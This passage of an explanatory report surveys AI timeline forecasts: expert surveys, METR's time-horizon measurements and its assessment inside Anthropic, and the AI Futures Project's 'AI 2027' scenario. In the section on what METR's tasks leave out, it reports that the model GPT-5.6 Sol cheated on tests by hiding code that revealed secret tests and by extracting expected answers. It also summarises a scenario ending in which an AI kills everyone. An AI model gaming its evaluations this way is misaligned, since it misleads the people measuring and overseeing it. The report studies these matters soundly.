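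Grace and colleagues also estimated a date by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extrapolating at the same speed. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. The method ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% said the first half. On the other hand, progress in one area does not amount to a machine that does everything, and the last part of the way to human level may be the hardest.

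### Why "tasks" and "occupations" give different dates

Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. But all three surveys found a large gap, the smallest being 69 years in 2023, so it was not the result of one unusual sample.

The team does not know what causes it, but mentions two differences between the questions. Only people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it.

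The assumption about disruption probably explains little. If respondents think there is a 10% chance that a disaster permanently stops AI research, the chance of HLMI would reach 50% when the original forecast reaches about 56%, which is probably no more than a decade or so later.

The preliminary questions look more important. A respondent who has just given 2110 as the date for the job they think will be hardest to automate can hardly say that every job will be automatable by 2050. "Every task" also includes the hardest task, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt people to think of it, and they may imagine a machine that is generally better than people. If so, someone could consistently give both dates, expecting machines to surpass people at most things by 2047 and at the last few by 2116. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about all occupations without the preliminary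 questions.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and her colleagues also varied the form of the question at random. They gave half the respondents three probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each. The other half got three time periods and were asked for the probability that AI would reach the milestone within each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers for HLMI before any processing.

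| What respondents had to give | Median answers for HLMI |
|---|---|
| A number of years | 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50%, 50 years for 90% |
| A probability | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |

People asked when HLMI would become 50% likely typically said in 20 years. People asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years typically said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The team assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and the difference in their answers must have come from the form of the question.

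In the processed answers, respondents given one form of the question put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, at about 2040, and those given the other put it 34 years away, at about 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. The whole 2022 sample, with both forms combined, had put it 37 years away. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected a shorter wait, which is good evidence that opinion had moved.

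### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent gave only three points, for example a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points to estimate the probability of HLMI by each year, then averaged those probabilities across respondents. The headline date for HLMI is the year in which this average passes 50%.

The team used curves called gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the chance was 99.98% on the fitted curve. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points and found that the overall result changed little.

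Whether the answers are combined by mean or median makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 0%, 1%, 2%, 57% and 90%. The mean is 30%, but the median is 2%. For 2150 they might say 5%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, which gives a mean of 72% and a median of 95%. The mean therefore tends to give a higher chance than the median of both a very early date and a very late one. The real answers about full automation look rather like this. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%.

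Averaging the years people gave does not work, because a few gave enormous numbers. When asked how long it would take for full automation to become 50% likely, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000.

Adamczewski also combined the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, and used the median instead of the mean.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
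|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski gives 2110 for full automation, while the original paper gives 2116.) A headline could therefore report 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the same answers. He is moderately confident that the questions should be combined, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean.

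Which average to use depends on what the forecast is for. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean makes more sense for someone who has to act without knowing which researcher is right, because it gives every researcher's estimate equal weight. If a third of experts think a bridge will collapse and the rest are sure it won't, the median expert expects no collapse, but the risk is still too high to drive over it.

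He found that people had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the date for full automation, which made the field look more confident of early arrival than it was. His suggested summary includes the disagreement among respondents, a quarter of whom gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1% and a quarter a chance above 60%. Journalists also exaggerated the agreement on other questions. TIME wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but the paper reports broad agreement.

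### A panel that answers every month

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 respondents, and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in the month the results came out. By then the answers were 21 months old, and they reflect what researchers thought before the advances of 2025 more than what they think now.

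The Forecasting Research Institute avoids such delays by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as a three-year project that follows the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defines strictly as a machine that beats the 90th-percentile professional at desk work.

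Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a machine exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median year of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

It is a little surprising that the superforecasters gave the earlier date, because they had been more cautious than the experts the year before. In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. When the panel answered again in 2026, the superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people stayed close to their first answer, and only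 15% raised it by more than a full level.

In 2026 the experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9, the same level as agriculture, by 2040, and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. That adds up to a 35% chance of something like Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI". Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, though the figures are not strictly comparable because one is an average and the other comes from medians. If both are roughly right, many of the experts think AI could change the world as much as farming did before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI. An institute that wants to prepare for the change should probably pay more attention to the 35% figure than to the date for AGI.

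### The mistake in the scenario question

One of the panel's first questions, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that experts on average gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer, and a 28% chance to the slow one.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from November 2025, objected that even the survey's slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no matching scenario to choose. The critic worried that calling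 this scenario "slow" would push everyone's answers towards faster progress.

One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the scenario that best matched their views, so people who expected stagnation could choose the slow one. The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This reply fairly defends the question as a rough way to sort opinions, but it does not address the worry about the label. The institute could settle that worry by giving different versions of the question to different respondents.

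The critic's other objection was more damaging. The institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Suppose one expert is certain that progress by 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both experts' average forecast of the vote is 23%, but only the second believes there is a 23% chance of a clearly rapid scenario.

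A forum user called titotal helped persuade the institute that this was an error. In December 2025 the institute changed its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question does not have this fault, because the panel had to give the probability of a yes-or-no event, that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The result still depends on what future panellists are willing to call AGI, and the dispute over whether it has already arrived suggests that they may argue about it for years.

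### Who gets asked

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so the results could be misleading if the other 85% had different views. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains how she tried to prevent this. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and she paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. A similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

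She also compared the people who responded with those who did not. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier. If anything, their underrepresentation makes the published date slightly too late.

A larger problem is that Grace invites people who publish papers, while companies keep some of their best work secret. Anthropic, for example, generally does not publish research that makes its models more capable. People who do that work may therefore be missing from the list, and their views may differ from those of other researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading laboratories.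 The sample is too small to show how large the difference is across the field, and the interviews cannot show which side is right. Laboratory staff see new systems earlier, but they have chosen to work there and have money at stake.

Respondents to the 2023 survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about equally likely to be broadly right or wrong. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within 30 years.

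In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a report that included a poll of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They disagreed seriously with Anthropic's founders, who expected a great deal from scaling. But the respondents were judging a method, not giving a date, so someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI in 2032 if they think researchers will find the missing ideas quickly.

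In a February 2026 poll connected with the Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave much earlier dates than the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The middle half of them gave a year between about 2032 and 2037 as the date by which AGI was 50% likely. The equivalent range in the 2023 survey, which asked about the automation of all tasks or occupations, ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

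Some of this difference comes from the definitions, since automating everything is a higher standard than most versions of AGI, and some comes from the two years of progress between the surveys. But the choice of people probably matters most. The panel's experts answered only two or three months after the safety leaders, using a definition that leaves out physical work, and gave a median of 2050. People who expect AGI within ten years have a much stronger reason to take a job in AI safety than people who expect it in 2100. The safety leaders also read one another's forecasts. Their agreement on a range of about five years is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if 59 strangers had reached it separately.

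### Using the answers

Grace does not consider the dates very reliable. In the same guide, AI Impacts recommends treating them as rough estimates and responding with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. She thinks they are still worth collecting because governments and companies have to bet on some view of the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She adds that the surveys disproved a common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction.

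The median respondent in 2023 put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is fairly strong evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the result.

The number itself is much less reliable. The post criticising the panel cites a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. A figure that can change this much is too unstable to multiply by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. But the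 surveys show that many AI researchers do not call the risk negligible when asked directly.

The dates are more useful for a decision with a low threshold. Holden Karnofsky justified Open Philanthropy's AI programme by a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Both forecasts in the 2023 survey meet that threshold, which would put the deadline at 2043. The average forecast reaches 10% by 2027 for HLMI and by 2037 for full automation, even though their medians are 69 years apart. But among respondents asked for the probability of full automation within 20 years, the median answer was 2%, and a minority with much higher answers raised the average. A funder who rejects that minority's view would need a reason to think it is wrong.

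A decision that depends on the middle of the forecast, such as whether to support MIRI's call for an immediate worldwide halt, is harder. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2110, so people on either side of that argument can find a date in the survey that supports their view.

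## METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the measurement of AI abilities

Even the people who build AI disagree by decades about when it will reach human level. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and the British government's AI Security Institute work on the narrower question of what the newest systems can do now. Their founders could start this work without knowing the date, because they only had to believe that human-level AI might come with little warning and that the companies building it should not be the only ones checking.

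### Why measurement needed its own institutes

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. In December 2023 METR announced that it was becoming independent and would assess whether the most advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society. Its early mission, as quoted in the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*, was to build a science of assessing risks "so that humanity is informed before developing transformative AI systems".

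This was partly an answer to Yudkowsky, who had argued that nothing would work as a fire alarm for human-level AI. A regular public measurement by people who don't sell AI might work as one, but only if somebody has decided beforehand which result should make people act. Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress is one attempt at this. METR has also had to revise a list on its website as AI improved. It removed finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes, explaining in a footnote that AI systems can now do this.

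The British government made a similar case in 2023. In a speech that October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". His government launched the AI Safety Institute the next month, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Its mission was to minimise surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, a task that would have been much less necessary if ministers had had a forecast they trusted.

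In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than freedom of speech. A system can help somebody make a weapon long before it matches people at most intellectual tasks, so the case for the institute now depends even less on when human-level AI arrives.

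A state institute has public money and can compare its results with secret intelligence, while a non-profit can publish without a minister's approval. Neither can test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models at no charge. Developers can attach conditions to this access. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

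### How the time horizon works

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on AI tests were hard to relate to practical work. For example, a manager can't tell from a model's 70% score on a programming test which work to hand over to it.

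METR starts by timing people on tasks. In early 2026 its main set had 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2.

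The model then tries each task six times, and reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one-half when t equals h, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and k = 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, because 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Its chance reaches 99% only for tasks of about 36 seconds.

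An employer who needs 99% reliability would therefore get much less from this model than "one hour" suggests. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. It finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at nearly the same rate, and expects stricter ones to do the same. If so, requiring more reliability delays every forecast date by a fixed amount. In the example, the 50% horizon is 99 times the 99% horizon, or 6.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, then in a little over two years the model's successors will complete with 99% reliability the tasks it now completes half the time.

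The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than a person. A system that fails a task at its 50% horizon may fail again on a second try. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

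### From an hour to a month

The table gives horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of older models with a larger set of tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
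| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Starting from one hour in March 2025, the horizon has to double about 7.4 times to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. If every doubling takes seven months, it would get there in 52 months, in mid-2029. At four months per doubling, it would take 30 months, until autumn 2027.

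METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing depends on which models and tasks it includes. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days, or six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven. Among models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and among those released since 2024, every 89 days. With METR's older, smaller set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The newer tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised GPT-5's, which made the trend steeper.

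METR argues that a constant doubling time fits the data well. But its published comparison of curves stops in March 2025, and the doubling times for later periods are shorter. A single straight line fitted to all the data since 2019 averages the faster recent progress with the slower early progress, so it probably gives too late a date.

In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The trend up to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20. Seven weeks later she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

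METR published its update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 5.3 times in the 20 months after March 2025, with each doubling taking a little under four months.

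Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two more doublings. These would take until July 2027 at the recent rate, or until early 2028 if progress slowed to one doubling every seven months. The choice of rate now changes the forecast date by about seven months, down from nearly two years in March 2025.

An AI with a month-long horizon would succeed half the time at month-long tasks of the kind METR tests, which would not meet any of the definitions of human-level AI in the first section. Even so, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, which bases its forecasts partly on METR's time horizons, has called them the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

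### What the tasks leave out

METR's staff accept that the tasks cover only a small part of human work. They have found that horizons in other fields are also growing exponentially, but from very different levels. They expect the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, which affects the forecast date of human-level AI. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its horizon in software, and both double every four months, AI will reach a given horizon in that occupation 6.6 doublings, or more than two years, later than in software.

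The tasks are also much tidier than ordinary jobs. They come with full instructions, nobody has to negotiate with a colleague, and a program can score the result. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project when they begin. An experienced employee would finish much of the work sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do what that employee does in a day. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and its performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

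For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test is part of AI research, so the first result counts against a quick intelligence explosion more directly than poor results in law or medicine would. But one round of tests doesn't show how fast AI is improving at judgement, which a forecaster would need to know.

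Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In May, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the times recorded for humans matter in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR counts only the people who succeed, so a task that many people gave up on looks shorter than it was. Allowing for the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the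 trend line without changing its slope.

This is fairly reassuring for a forecaster, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent rate. An error that grows with task length could distort a forecast more. If METR's most skilled people did the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look too short compared with the others, and the slope of the trend would change. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

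Cheating also makes AI abilities harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same software, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. If better models cheat more and reviewers miss some of it, part of the measured growth in time horizons comes from increased cheating.

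Even the software that runs the tests has some effect on the results. METR recently switched to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. These changes are well within METR's margins of error, but they are a good reason not to give much weight to small differences between models.

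### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders can use time horizons to judge publicly available models, but an intelligence explosion would probably begin with models the public can't use. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

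METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Unreleased models affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier estimate, made before it had data on its latest internal models, was about 1.7.

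When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may not have sped up as much.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI adds the other 0.8. If the true acceleration is 1.4, AI adds only 0.32. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further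 acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including the analysis of bottlenecks, and said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the exercise, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR also said that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

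There are some reasons to trust METR. Mowshowitz notes that its team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, badly framed staff survey.

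The August version of that report shows why outside access matters. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which nobody outside the company could have known from the public report.

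METR is also trying to measure directly how much AI helps researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment measured this gain, whereas Anthropic's informal reports of a twelvefold gain relied on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which are often wrong. But the pilot did not compare either model with working unaided, and it covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success.

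### The contrary evidence from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

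AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI reduces this to nothing. The other work still takes 70% of the original time, so the researcher gets only about 1.4 times as much done. A larger speedup would require AI to take over some of that remaining work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Models did badly on these kinds of judgement in METR's November tests.

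In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that internal data from Google and OpenAI also undermine the time-horizon trend. Both companies have published the length of real tasks that AI completes for their staff. Naam estimated that, by METR's method, the best models of September would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared estimates for the same models, the gap fell to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

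Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from Epoch's index rather than measured by METR, and some of the requests that staff give to AI may be impossible, which would lower the internal figures. But the gap is too large for the conversion to explain entirely, and it is in the direction METR's own warnings suggest. How much it matters for forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A steady 33-fold gap would put real work five doublings behind the tests, which is 20 months at four months a doubling. Naam believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend will not give a date for the automation of real research.

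His data do not include Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use of AI than OpenAI has. So AI may have doubled the pace at Anthropic and made little difference at Google. That would fit METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers combined. But the companies use different indexes, and neither has published enough for outsiders to compare them.

DeepMind's position may also have changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running DeepMind from Demis Hassabis in August, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He could mean that progress has accelerated since October, or that AI has replaced more and more human effort while the pace stayed the same.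 A third possibility is that DeepMind would have slowed down without AI's help, since new ideas get harder to find, as Cotra points out. A steady index is consistent with the second and third explanations but not the first. An outside team with the access METR had at Anthropic could look for evidence of which is right.

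## The AI Futures Project and its forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit that mainly produces forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo co-founded it after he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He had worked there on forecasting and governance, and said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it reached AGI. He also refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result, but OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares.

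Kokotajlo already had a record as a forecaster. In a scenario he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips and models that reason in written steps. By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, but such claims were usually vague. Kokotajlo's group wanted to publish a forecast detailed enough for people to argue with and to check years later. The group needed no frontier models and little money, but it had to be independent, because an AI laboratory's employees can hardly publish a scenario in which their employer destroys the world.

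### What "AI 2027" claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the story, OpenBrain's AI agents are still unreliable assistants in 2025, though its newest public model has already been trained with 10²⁷ operations, fifty times as many as GPT-4. OpenBrain then uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has an AI that outperforms its best programmers, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence, which takes over most of the economy within another year or two.

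*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control, but power ends up with a few dozen technology owners and American officials. Scott Alexander compares this outcome to feudalism in *Introducing AI 2027*. The story is based on trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

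The year 2027 was roughly the authors' mode, or single most likely year, for superintelligence, and their medians were later. Many readers took it to be the year by which the authors thought superintelligence was 50% likely, a misreading surely encouraged by the single year in the title. Alexander explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and that other members' medians ranged into the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to correct the misunderstanding.

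They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would come next, and this method also tends to produce early dates. Suppose the path to superintelligence has four steps, each of which most likely takes six months but sometimes takes much longer, and averages a year. If each step in the story takes its most likely time, the story reaches superintelligence in two years, although the path takes four years on average.

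### Milestones in place of AGI

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI because people define it so differently. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead defines several milestones by what an AI could do if it were placed in the present day.

| Milestone | Informal meaning | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's compute, AI does as much coding alone as the human programmers would do without AI |
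| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | An AC that can also, with 1% of the compute, judge research as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could automate 95% of American remote-work jobs |

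An AC or a SAR could be useless at law or medicine, so neither meets any of the first section's definitions of human-level AI. TED-AI is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI but somewhat stricter, because it has to match the top experts.

### From coding to research judgement

The model first estimates when an AC will arrive. It extends METR's trend in time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete, to the length at which the forecaster thinks AI could replace a company's programmers. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in compute and staff, which would delay it, and for AI's help with the research, which would bring it forward.

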